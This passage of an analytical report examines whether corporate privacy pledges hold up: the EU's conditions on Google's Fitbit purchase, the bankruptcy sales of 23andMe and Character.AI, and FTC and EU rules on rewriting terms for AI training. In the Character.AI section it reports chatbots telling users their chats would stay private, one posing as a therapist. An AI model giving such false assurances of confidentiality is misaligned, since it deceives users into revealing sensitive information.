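The advertising ban covers users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and, by a special definition, the United Kingdom. It also covers visitors who use the app there for more than 30 days in a row. An American who uses the app in Spain for six weeks straight could therefore gain protection he lacks at home, where he must rely on Google's public promise and the deception rule.

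The European Commission limited the ban to Europe and declined to deal with privacy as such because it was protecting competition in European advertising markets. In its press release, *Mergers* (2020), it answered people who feared losing track of their health data by pointing to the GDPR, which forbids companies to process such data without explicit consent or another specific exception.

Within Europe, Google can still use the data to develop products, do research and run health services. Critics thought these were the most valuable uses. One company told the Commission that Google had paid a significant premium for Fitbit and was willing to give up advertising use, so it must expect to profit elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Google/Fitbit*, a critique on the publisher's competition law blog, argues that the Commission was inconsistent. It worried that Google could combine Fitbit's data with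 its own in ways no rival could match in advertising, but dismissed the same concern in digital healthcare, where Google could use data from Fitbit users worldwide.

The Commission replied that digital healthcare was still young and had many competitors, and that companies could get health data from other sources, such as smartphones and medical records. The critics consider this reply superficial, because a watch that touches the skin all day collects different data than a phone or a doctor's visit does. Their argument is stronger, at least on the data, because the Commission never compared the 91 types of data that Fitbit collected with what was available elsewhere.

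A more technical objection was what the Commission called "algorithm contamination". If Google trained YouTube's recommendation system partly on the sleep data of consenting users, the advertising system would never receive that data but might still be influenced by it through the recommendations. The Commission accepted Google's argument that the effect on ads would be extremely small and that preventing it would be burdensome and prone to error. It also noted that users could refuse to let YouTube have the data. That was a reasonable view in 2020, but the estimate came from Google, and the published decision omits the figure. The problem would be larger if a company trained one general AI model on health data and used it across many products, including advertising. There is no public evidence that Google has done this with Fitbit data.

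Other regulators were less satisfied. Google's *Undertaking to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) offered similar terms, with a separate trustee for Australia. The Australian regulator rejected them because it doubted that it could monitor and enforce such long-term promises, but Google completed the purchase anyway. The head of the CMA also criticised the European remedies. Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* was more favourable, calling the separate data store innovative.

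### What has happened to Fitbit's data since

Google began moving Fitbit users to Google accounts in 2023 and soon required one for new devices. 9to5Google's *Fitbit will delete data if you don't migrate to Google Account* (2025) reported that Google had postponed the original 2025 deadline to February 2026. Google later postponed it again, and the old accounts stopped working on 19 May 2026. Google (2026) warned that on 15 July it would start deleting the data of users who had not moved.

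This resembles Facebook's decision to make Oculus owners use a Facebook account, and some users objected for similar reasons. Wareable's *After the initial February cut-off date, Fitbit accounts now have until May* mentions worries about advertising and about so much data ending up with Google. The move did not break the merger conditions. They never promised that Fitbit accounts would survive, and they required Google to put any data moved to a Google account into the separate store. As a result, European users depend on that store, and on the trustee's checks of it, more than they did when their data was in a Fitbit account.

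In August 2023 noyb, the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, also filed complaints on behalf of Fitbit users in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands. It said that Fitbit forced new users to agree to transfers of their data outside the EU and let them withdraw consent only by deleting their accounts. The merger conditions do not restrict such transfers, so noyb had to rely on the GDPR.

In May 2026 Google turned the Fitbit app into Google Health and added a paid AI coach built on its Gemini AI models. The coach comments on users' sleep and plans their workouts, and Americans can upload medical records for it to summarise. In *A new era for your wellness*, Helgren (2026) announced the change for Google and wrote that the company would "continue to keep this commitment" not to use Fitbit users' health data for ads.

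The coach uses Fitbit data much more heavily than the old app did, and the conditions allow this. Users can choose whether other Google services use their Fitbit data, but the coach is exempt because its main purpose is health. Google's general Gemini chatbot presumably is not exempt, so it would need the user's permission. The advertising ban does not address the complaints in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* (Bhatia, 2026) that the AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data.

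Google has also started to bring in health data from elsewhere. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with Flo, a period and pregnancy tracking app. The two companies had earlier agreed to settle a privacy lawsuit for $56 million, and Google said its coach asks for explicit consent, according to TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*. The merger conditions define protected data as data that comes from a Google or Fitbit device or that the user types into one of their apps. Read literally, this leaves out anything Google Health imports from another company's app. Google promises more broadly on a help page that health and wellness data in Google Health "won't be used for Google Ads". For imported data, that promise may be an ordinary pledge of the kind the Commission refused to rely on in 2020.

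The condition on access for other apps has also become relevant. Fitbit (2025) told developers that it would retire its old data-sharing system in September 2026 and that they would have to move to a new Google one. The conditions permit a replacement if it works about as well as the original. App makers who think Google has wrongly cut them off can use a fast-track dispute procedure. Users who suspect Google has used their data for ads have no similar procedure, although they can write to the trustee.

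### Two purchases without conditions

Google gave assurances about data in two earlier acquisitions, DoubleClick and Nest, but no regulator made those assurances a condition of either deal.

DoubleClick placed ads on other companies' websites and used cookies to follow people from one site to another. When Google agreed to buy it for $3.1 billion in 2007, privacy groups feared Google would link these browsing records to names it already had. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said privacy would be its "number one priority" when it considered new kinds of advertising products. The FTC approved the deal by four votes to one that December. The majority said the agency had no power to impose privacy conditions in a merger case that raised no competition problem. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions in 2008.

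Google kept the two sets of data apart by default for nearly a decade, and its privacy policy came to include a promise not to combine them without users' opt-in consent. Google deleted that promise in the summer of 2016. ProPublica reported that October that Google now linked the data by default for new accounts, while it asked existing users to opt in. Existing users therefore got what the old promise had offered them, but Google had dropped the general rule by editing a policy it controlled.

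Nest made internet-connected thermostats and smoke alarms. After Google bought it for $3.2 billion in 2014, Nest told customers it would keep using their information only to provide and improve its own products. Its founder, Tony Fadell, said any change would be transparent and customers would have to opt in. American regulators cleared the purchase without conditions. Nest operated separately until 2018, when it joined Google's hardware division. In 2019, Google began moving Nest customers to Google accounts and made a new pledge to keep video, audio and sensor readings from people's homes separate from advertising.

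| Purchase | Assurance about data | Merger condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleClick, 2007 | Browsing records kept apart from names unless users opt in | None | Google dropped the general rule in 2016 |
| Nest, 2014 | Data used only for Nest's own products | None | Nest joined Google in 2018, and Google made a new pledge on ads in 2019 |
| Fitbit, 2019 | Health data not used for Google's ads | Yes, for Europe, until 2030 | Google says it has kept the pledge, and no breach is public |

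### Did the condition make the difference?

The only pledge in the table backed by a merger condition also has the cleanest record. That may be partly because of the condition, but Google also had much less to gain from using Fitbit's data in ads than from using DoubleClick's. DoubleClick was an advertising business, and linking its records to named accounts made those records directly more valuable.

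Google told the Commission that Fitbit's data could help to target ads worth at most 0.5% of its search advertising revenue and 0.5% of its display advertising revenue. Google earned about $147 billion from ads worldwide in 2020, and 0.5% of that is roughly $735 million a year. That is the total revenue from those ads, and the gain from better targeting would be only part of it. If targeting raised the revenue by a tenth, which is a guess, Google would earn an extra $74 million a year, or $740 million over the ten years of the condition. A 4% chance of the maximum fine would cancel this out. So would losing a fairly modest number of customers who bought a tracker on the understanding that their heart rate data would never be used for advertising.

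Google had an incentive to give a low estimate. The Commission thought the data mattered more, partly because Google might use it to draw conclusions about people who had never owned a Fitbit. Every company that gave the Commission a useful answer on this question agreed that the data would strengthen Google in online advertising, though some were competitors with an interest in saying so. But even if the true figure were several times higher, Fitbit would remain a minor source of advertising data for a company that already knows what people search for.

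Google's conduct elsewhere also suggests that the condition was not the main reason. Google says it keeps the Fitbit pledge for all users, including Americans, whom the condition does not protect. It also kept Google Fit's data out of its ads before the merger, and no regulator required its 2019 pledge about Nest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders cannot easily check any of these statements, and Google may find it simplest to treat everyone alike now that it has built a separate data store for European users. Still, Google seems willing to leave data from people's bodies and homes out of its ads when the data is worth little to advertisers and using it would cause outrage.

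The condition has a clearer effect on what Google had not volunteered. Without it, European users would probably not have a separate data store that an outsider inspects or a guaranteed choice over whether Search and YouTube can use their data, and other health apps would have no assurance of keeping their access until 2030.

It is also too early to compare the records directly. Google's promise about DoubleClick lasted nine years, and an observer in 2013 would have counted it as a success. The Fitbit condition is not quite six years old. The condition will matter most if health data becomes much more valuable for advertising, for example because people start asking an AI coach which running shoes or supplements to buy. Google would then have a reason to change its mind, similar to the one it had with DoubleClick. Until December 2030 it would need the Commission's permission to use the data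 for advertising in Europe, but elsewhere it could start by rewriting a help page.

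## Bankruptcy: 23andMe and Character.AI

A company that runs out of money has to sell what it can, and its customers' data may be one of the few assets buyers want. The company also has less reason to keep its privacy promises, because it will soon have no customers whose trust it could lose, and a fine would mostly reduce what its creditors get back. In the United States, a bankruptcy judge decides whether the company can sell the data and on what terms.

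Two recent cases involve unusually sensitive data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe sold itself in 2025 along with the DNA results of about 13 million customers. Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI characters, has been trying to sell itself and its users' conversations since October 2026.

### Toysmart and the rule it led to

Toysmart was an online toy shop that promised customers it would "never" share their information with a third party. It failed in 2000 and advertised its customer list for sale, including children's names and birthdays. The FTC sued under the deception rule, then proposed a settlement. It would have let Toysmart sell the list only with the rest of the business, and only to a buyer in a related market who agreed to keep Toysmart's privacy promises. Dozens of states objected that "never" allowed no such exception, and the judge would not approve the settlement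 before a buyer had come forward. Toysmart's promise held because a subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, agreed in January 2001 to pay $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

In 2005 Congress wrote a rule for such cases, which is now part of section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It works like this:

1. When a company files for bankruptcy, its property goes into an "estate" that the court supervises. The company usually keeps running the business and asks the judge for permission to sell it.
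2. The judge looks at the privacy policy in force on the day of filing. If the company never told customers that it would keep their data from outsiders, the special rule does not apply.
3. If the policy does restrict transfers, the judge decides whether the proposed sale is consistent with it. A consistent sale needs no further privacy review under this rule.
4. If the sale conflicts with the policy, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman. This is an independent expert who advises the court on the sale of personal data.
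5. The judge can then approve the sale after weighing the circumstances, unless somebody shows that it would violate another law.

Even a promise as absolute as Toysmart's can therefore be overridden in bankruptcy. Judge Brian Walsh, who handled the 23andMe case, concluded that Congress wanted the rule to allow bankrupt companies to deal with and "possibly to contravene privacy policies that prove inconvenient" (US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *Memorandum Opinion*, June 2025). The ombudsman can slow a sale and suggest alternatives, but cannot veto it.

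Most companies never reach step four, because their privacy policies already allow them to transfer data if they sell the business. One sentence allowing this makes the sale consistent with the policy, so the court does not have to appoint an ombudsman. A company could even add the sentence shortly before filing for bankruptcy by using the policy's amendment clause. The legal scholar Christopher Bradley called this "an invitation for mischief", and Walsh agreed, though he thought the mischief would be limited. A company that never published a privacy policy has even fewer restrictions.

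The rule also seems to leave out employees, because it covers only policies that a company discloses when offering a product or service. This gap may start to matter. Google has offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train AI models, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

A sale can go through with hardly any scrutiny if nobody complains. Walsh knew of only one earlier sale of this kind that included genetic data, by the bankrupt testing company Invitae in 2024. Nobody objected to that sale on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman.

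### How 23andMe came to be sold

23andMe tests customers' saliva and tells them about their ancestry and their risk of certain diseases. More than 80% of its customers agreed to let it use their data for medical research. In 2023 hackers obtained the personal data of about seven million customers, and the legal claims that followed were perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances. It filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025.

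That May, seven bidders took part in the auction, which opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute came second with $146 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up and funded the non-profit to buy the company back. TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million. The court allowed another round of bidding, and TTAM won when Regeneron did not raise its bid.

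Between the bankruptcy filing and the June hearing, 1.9 million 23andMe customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts.

23andMe had told customers different things in different places. In every version of its privacy policy since 2007, it warned that it might sell their information as part of a merger or an asset sale, and said that the buyer would have to follow the policy. But in some versions it also wrote, in a summary, that it did not sell individual data without explicit consent. Until December 2022 it told Californians in bold type that "we do not sell your Personal Information". Its main privacy page opened with "Your privacy comes first" in very large letters.

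### The ombudsman and the judge

23andMe first asked Walsh to rule that it did not need an ombudsman. He declined, and the parties later agreed to have one. The US Trustee chose Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, who delivered a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June.

Richards thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer understood that the company could sell their data in a bankruptcy, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy*, a law firm's critical summary of his report. 23andMe had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007 but did not mention bankruptcy in it before June 2022. Many customers rarely logged in, so they may never have seen the changes. Richards also counted promises elsewhere on the website as part of the company's policy. He could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with that policy, or that it would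 break no other law.

He recommended that 23andMe get each customer's consent before transferring their data. Failing that, TTAM could take the data but not use a customer's information until that customer agreed. His third and weakest option was to notify customers of the sale and remind them that they could delete their data.

Walsh took a narrower view, counting only the formal policy in force on the day 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. He reasoned that a judge has to decide quickly whether a case needs an ombudsman, and that Congress can't have meant for the judge to study every old version and web page first. The formal policy permitted the sale, so the law may not have required an ombudsman, though Walsh said he might well have appointed one anyway.

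Walsh also gave little weight to the late mention of bankruptcy. 23andMe had always said that it might sell its assets, and a bankruptcy court's supervision does not change the nature of a sale. Loeb & Loeb made much the same point, noting that if 23andMe had sold itself a year earlier there would have been no such proceeding. Walsh and the law firm have the better argument here. Richards had a stronger argument about the website, because a customer who reads "Your privacy comes first" and ticks a box has probably not thought about who might own the company in ten years. Walsh's answer was about what Congress meant by "policy", which does not settle what customers believed.

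Walsh agreed that requiring consent would protect customers well, but gave three reasons against it. The sale would change little for customers, who would deal with the same staff under the same policy. A consent requirement might also lead TTAM to withdraw or pay less. Finally, the company could reach the same result by another legal route without asking for consent.

The second reason shows that TTAM was paying partly for data from customers who would probably never have answered a request for consent. Wojcicki testified that the customers in California and Texas alone were equivalent to about three years of growth. If most customers had been likely to say yes, asking them would have been a nuisance but no threat to the sale.

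### What the states wanted

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale. In *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), the state attorneys general wrote that they did not oppose every sale but wanted each customer's express, informed consent first. They added that people cannot change their DNA after somebody misuses it, and that DNA also contains information about relatives who never bought a test. Several states require a genetic-testing company to get separate consent before it transfers a customer's data. In Florida, selling someone's DNA results without express consent can be a felony.

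They also responded to the argument that customers could simply delete their accounts. Many people, they said, did not know about the sale or their right to delete, and a buyer could adopt 23andMe's policies on the first day and later remove that right without the court or the customers having any say.

Most of the states settled their objections or stopped opposing the sale before or during the hearing, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. 23andMe and TTAM argued that federal bankruptcy law overrides these states' laws whenever a company's privacy policy allows a sale. No court seemed to have ruled on this argument before, and Walsh rejected it. He wrote that if it were right, a bankrupt company with a loose enough privacy policy could sell customer data to convicted identity thieves even if a state had banned such sales.

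This may be the most useful part of the ruling for customers of other companies, because state law still applies even when a permissive privacy policy lets a company avoid an ombudsman.

The five states lost anyway because of how 23andMe structured the deal. It would first move the data and the rest of the business into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The state laws restrict transfers of genetic data to another person or a third party, but Walsh decided that a wholly owned subsidiary was not a third party for this purpose. Otherwise, a company that reorganised itself to improve security might first need consent from millions of people. The sale needed no consent either, since none of these laws covers a change in a testing company's ownership.

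The states objected that this was a legal trick, since TTAM would end up with the data just as it would in a direct sale. Walsh called neither side's argument "preposterous". He also noted that 23andMe could have kept the data and made TTAM the company's owner through a reorganisation plan. That would have taken months and cost perhaps $20 million, and the buyer's additional privacy promises would not have applied. His reading of the laws is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap. A company that must get customers' consent to sell their DNA results separately can transfer those results without consent by selling itself.

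Walsh did limit the exception. It would not cover moving data to an affiliate that markets pharmaceuticals, for example. He also left the states free to renew their objections if the sale to TTAM failed and Regeneron became the buyer instead.

### The conditions of the 23andMe sale

TTAM agreed to keep the privacy policy that was in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. Customers will always be able to delete their data and withdraw from research. TTAM also promised to obey privacy laws from which a non-profit might be exempt, not to share personal information with insurers, and to accept limits on any future merger, sale or bankruptcy. It would set up an independent privacy board within 90 days and offer customers two years of identity-theft monitoring. According to Walsh, nobody disputed that many customers would have more protection than before.

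These promises are harder to enforce than the conditions on Google's purchase of Fitbit, because TTAM forms its own privacy board instead of answering to a monitoring trustee. Walsh acknowledged that a court cannot guarantee the data's safety after a sale closes. For the same reason, he declined to adopt Richards's suggestion that TTAM be required to always act in customers' best interests. He asked who would decide what that duty required and who could enforce it, and said he had no power to create the institutions it would need.

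23andMe completed the sale in 2025. Walsh had counted in the deal's favour that part of the money would go to victims of the data breach, who were the main creditors. But the $3.25 million settlement he approved in February 2026 with more than 300,000 former Canadian customers works out to less than $11 each, based on figures in Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Judge Approves Canadian Data Breach Deal, Legal Fees* (2026).

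### Character.AI's chats

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users talk with characters that they or others created, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. Several families sued, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to suicides and mental illness, and the company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026. By October it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and sought permission to sell all or nearly all of its assets free of outstanding claims, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

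Character.AI's privacy policy, like 23andMe's, combined a promise with an exception. The company told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but reserved the right to transfer their information if it sold the business. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to document earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes. The Delaware court does not have to follow Walsh's approach, but if it does, the July version will apply. This is close to the mischief Bradley warned about, although the update may have changed nothing important.

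The chatbots had also promised users privacy. The Trustee quoted one as telling a user that it would not share their conversations "without your explicit permission". When two consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). No executive wrote these sentences, and a judge who reads "policy" as narrowly as Walsh did would ignore them. But users saw them while deciding what to reveal, and few privacy policies reach users at that point.

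On 27 October the Trustee asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. Character.AI replied that its policy already permitted the transfer. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 18 November he had ordered the appointment and the Trustee had picked a data privacy expert, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). By then the company had already chosen its opening bidder, and the auction was less than two weeks away.

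### The contract and the bidder

In October the same states had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract Character.AI filed on 5 November contained none of them.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI selected the bidder's $10 million offer as the opening bid for the app, the AI models and the user data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Character.AI gave assurances in the signed contract about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but that these expire when the sale closes. Character.AI gave them to the buyer, so users had little to rely on even before then. The buyer made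 no privacy commitments for the period after the sale. The contract also called for a court order that would let the data move without anyone's further consent and would impose no obligations on the buyer that it had not accepted.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected. The chat histories came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and sometimes a risk score Character.AI had given the user. The attorneys general said the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. They asked Shannon to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

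They also objected to the bidder's anonymity. Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The ombudsman and the Trustee then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). This did not resolve the states' complaint about what the buyer could do with the chats.

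Smirks and Pangs also won the auction on 1 December, but had to raise its bid to over $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, once the owner of Toysmart, won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not to the app or the chats.

The company answered its critics in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It said it was not selling user data "to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs would keep running the platform, and users' information would transfer with it so that users could still open their accounts and old chats. The company said that accounts belonging to users under 18, and any data associated with them, would not transfer. It also said the buyer was committed to maintaining Character.AI's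 safety and privacy standards.

The first part of this reply is fair. An app that remembers conversations is not much use without them, and the FTC was willing to accept a sale of Toysmart's whole business. But the FTC also wanted the buyer to agree to keep Toysmart's old promises, which is a stronger commitment than one made in a blog post.

Excluding under-18s' accounts would be a real concession and would at least partly meet one of the states' demands. But it will protect only the users Character.AI identifies as minors, so a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still have their chats sold. The sale will also include the AI models, and Jones argues that the court should first find out whether the company built them with data it had no right to collect.

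Jones wants Shannon to pause the sale for this reason. A pause would be expensive, since about four months of losses at the rate the company reported in October would equal the winning bid. Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and could approve it, reject it or ask for stronger terms. If Smirks and Pangs withdraws, Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder. The company hopes to close the sale around 31 December.

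### What protected users in each case

| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | DNA results and health information from about 13 million customers | Chats and account data from more than 21 million US accounts, minus those of under-18s |
| Buyer | Non-profit led by the co-founder | New company backed by an investment firm |
| Price of the business | $305 million | Over $32 million |
| Deletion after the sale | Buyer promised it in perpetuity | No duty under the terms the states challenged in November |
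| Position in early December 2026 | Sale completed in 2025 | Awaiting the court's decision |

The buyer's identity mattered a lot in 23andMe's case. Walsh thought fresh consent unnecessary largely because customers would deal with the same business under a familiar leader. A sincere founder may well keep promises that she helped to make, as Shleifer and Summers would expect. But 23andMe's customers were lucky to get Wojcicki. Regeneron had won the first auction, and it lost the company only because she was willing to outbid it by $49 million. Character.AI's users will get an owner with no record of running such a service. Knowing who is behind it at least shows regulators whom to pursue, but it does not tell users how the owner will behave.

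State law mattered more than the five states' defeat suggests. The genetic privacy laws gave 23andMe and TTAM a reason to negotiate, and many of the states reached agreements with them. TTAM might have made the same promises voluntarily, but it made them while more than 30 states were objecting. The attorneys general have less specific law to use against Character.AI. Their public summary cites general bans on unfair and deceptive practices and a federal law that protects children under 13. An adult's confession to a chatbot therapist may be as private as a DNA test, but the attorneys general did not cite any law that requires separate consent before a company transfers it.

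The right to delete was the only protection that customers could use without waiting for a court, and 1.9 million 23andMe customers used it. It also made Judge Walsh more comfortable with the sale. Texas law gives people exclusive control over their DNA results, and Walsh held that customers exercise this control by acting, most simply by deleting their accounts. That puts the burden on customers, and Walsh recognised that some had lost their passwords, ignored their email or died.

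Character.AI's users can now delete their accounts or download their data. Deleting an account does not necessarily remove what a model has already learned from the user's chats, and nobody has publicly shown that the new owner must honour requests made after the sale. Users who do not want their chats to go to Smirks and Pangs would be wise to delete them before the sale closes.

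## Rewriting the terms when the business model changes

A company can also reverse a pledge without being sold or running out of money. Most privacy policies let the company amend them, so a company that finds a more profitable use for its customers' data can publish a new version that allows it. American law restricts this mainly by holding companies to what they promised when they collected the data, while European law limits the reuse of data regardless of what they promised. AI labs have been rewriting their terms under both systems, generally with better results for large business customers than for ordinary users.

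### How an amendment clause works

Companies typically write that they may update their privacy policy from time to time and ask users to check back regularly. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Says If You Want to Use Data In a New Way* (2024) points out that this puts the burden of noticing changes on users, few of whom read the policy even once. They might hand over data under strict terms that the company loosens the next day without telling them.

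Some companies promise to announce changes to their terms by email or on screen, but this helps less if doing nothing counts as agreeing. Suppose an app has a million users and one in twenty ever changes a default setting. The company gets data from 50,000 people if the new use of data is off by default and from 950,000 if it is on, even though everyone gets the same notice and choice.

It also matters whether the new terms cover data the company already has. People who dislike a new policy can stop using the service to avoid handing over more data, but they cannot take back what the company already has.

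### Gateway Learning and the rule on old data

The FTC brought its first case over a rewritten privacy policy in 2004, against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. Gateway had told parents on its website that it did not "sell, rent or loan" personal information without their explicit consent, and that it never gave out information about children under 13. In April 2003 it began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the gender and age range of their children. Marketers used the data to send mail and make sales calls.

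That June, Gateway replaced the promise with a statement that it might give customers' details to "reputable companies" unless they objected. Its amendment clause said it would announce material changes on the site or by email and let people opt out. Gateway posted the new policy without saying that anything had changed, and until 1 July it kept renting out data collected under the old one.

In its complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the FTC accused the company of deception for breaking its promises about sharing data and announcing changes. It also accused the company of unfairness for applying its new policy to data it had already collected. Unfairness is a separate ground under Section 5 and covers practices that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A company with a well-drafted amendment clause may be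 able to show that it deceived nobody, since it warned people that the policy could change, but it would still have to answer the charge of unfairness.

"You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. The settlement required Gateway to get opt-in consent before sharing any data from the earlier period, although its clause had promised only an opt-out. A law firm concluded in a note reprinted on privacylawyer.ca (2005) that an amendment clause does not give a website the right to apply new terms to data it already holds. Jessica Rich, one of the two FTC staff contacts on the case, made the same distinction ten years later in her letter about WhatsApp.

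The rule is less solid than Beales made it sound. Gateway settled without admitting anything, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right, and the order bound only Gateway. When somebody asked whether the opt-in standard also applied under the privacy law for financial institutions, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret that law. Gateway had to give up only $4,608, its earnings from the rentals. In 2023 the FTC used the same argument against 1Health, a genetic-testing company it accused of retroactively widening its data-sharing terms, and 1Health paid $75,000.

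### Facebook's order and the $5 billion penalty

A consent order makes a second offence much more expensive. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had told people they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. Under the order, which the FTC made final in August 2012, Facebook had to get users' "affirmative express consent" before making changes that overrode their privacy preferences, and submit to outside assessments for 20 years. The order therefore made the FTC's general view of policy changes binding on Facebook.

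In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had begun to violate the order almost at once. Apps used by a person's Facebook friends could collect that person's data too. Facebook had disclosed this on its main privacy settings page, but removed the disclosure about four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data. Users who chose the strictest settings on that page still had their data shared unless they also found a separate page for apps. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, but according to the FTC, it did not fully stop until at least June 2018.

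Facebook did all this without rewriting a promise. It gave users the impression that they were in control while the settings did something else, which is closer to OkCupid's silent breach than to Gateway's new policy. The FTC also objected to Facebook's April 2018 data policy, which suggested that users would have to turn on facial recognition, when it was already on for tens of millions of them.

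Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. That was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, but only about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. The new 20-year order required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with personal liability for false statements. It also banned Facebook from targeting ads with phone numbers that people had provided for account security. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, argued that it did not change Facebook's financial incentives.

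The case is the best evidence that the FTC can impose a penalty large enough to matter. But the penalty came only after a first settlement, a second set of alleged violations and seven years. WhatsApp changed its terms in 2016, while the 2012 order was in force, and the FTC's announcement of the penalty lists no violation connected with that change.

### European law asks a different question

Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, a company must tell people what it will use their data for when it collects the data. The purpose limitation rule lets it use the data for another purpose later only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, people consent, or a specific law allows it. Each new use also needs a legal basis, and rewriting a privacy policy does not provide one. Facebook lacked a legal basis in the German WhatsApp case.

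Europeans still don't always get to opt in. Companies that train AI models usually rely on a legal basis called legitimate interests, which requires them to show that they need the data and that their interest outweighs the effect on people's rights. People can object. In June 2024, after regulators intervened, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead in the EU a year later, with a form for objecting. The training included posts that were years old. A consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused.

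European law can therefore be more permissive than the FTC's position on old data that a company once promised not to use. In other cases European law is stricter, because it applies whether or not the company made a promise.

| | Data collected before the change | Data collected after the change |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's position | Opt-in consent if the change is material and breaks an earlier promise | Clear notice, preferably with a chance to opt out |
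| EU and UK law | New purpose must be compatible with the old one, or have consent or a specific law behind it | Company needs a legal basis, and people can object if that basis is legitimate interests |

Regulators in Europe can also step in before any harm is proven. In *Millions of UK AI users* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, reported that it had obtained changes to AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of its interventions stopped companies from processing data until they could meet their legal obligations. The ICO's earlier consultation on generative AI also covered purpose limitation, according to the law firm Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025).

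### Where the FTC stands on AI companies

The FTC's technology blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (February 2024) applied the Gateway argument to AI. It warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024). The FTC recognised that companies might be tempted to do this because announcing the change openly could anger users. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* described the warning as strongly worded but late, since companies had been changing their policies for AI since at least the previous summer.

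A blog post is not legally binding, and the FTC has had new leadership since January 2025. In September of that year, it ordered seven companies with chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they use what people tell the chatbots, but the orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The OkCupid settlement of March 2026 is a better guide to how the agency enforces privacy promises. It shows that the current FTC will still act when a company secretly gives data to an AI developer in violation of its own policy, but may accept a settlement that requires no payment.

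The agency can also order a company to delete its models, which could worry an AI lab more than a fine. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A lab that had to discard a large model would lose far more than Gateway's $4,608, because it could not keep what it gained by breaking its promise.

The FTC's position on secretly applying new terms to old data is fairly clear, though courts have hardly tested it. The agency has a much weaker case against a lab that announces new terms, applies them to new data and offers an opt-out, so labs that take legal advice will choose that approach.

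### Mozilla stops saying "never"

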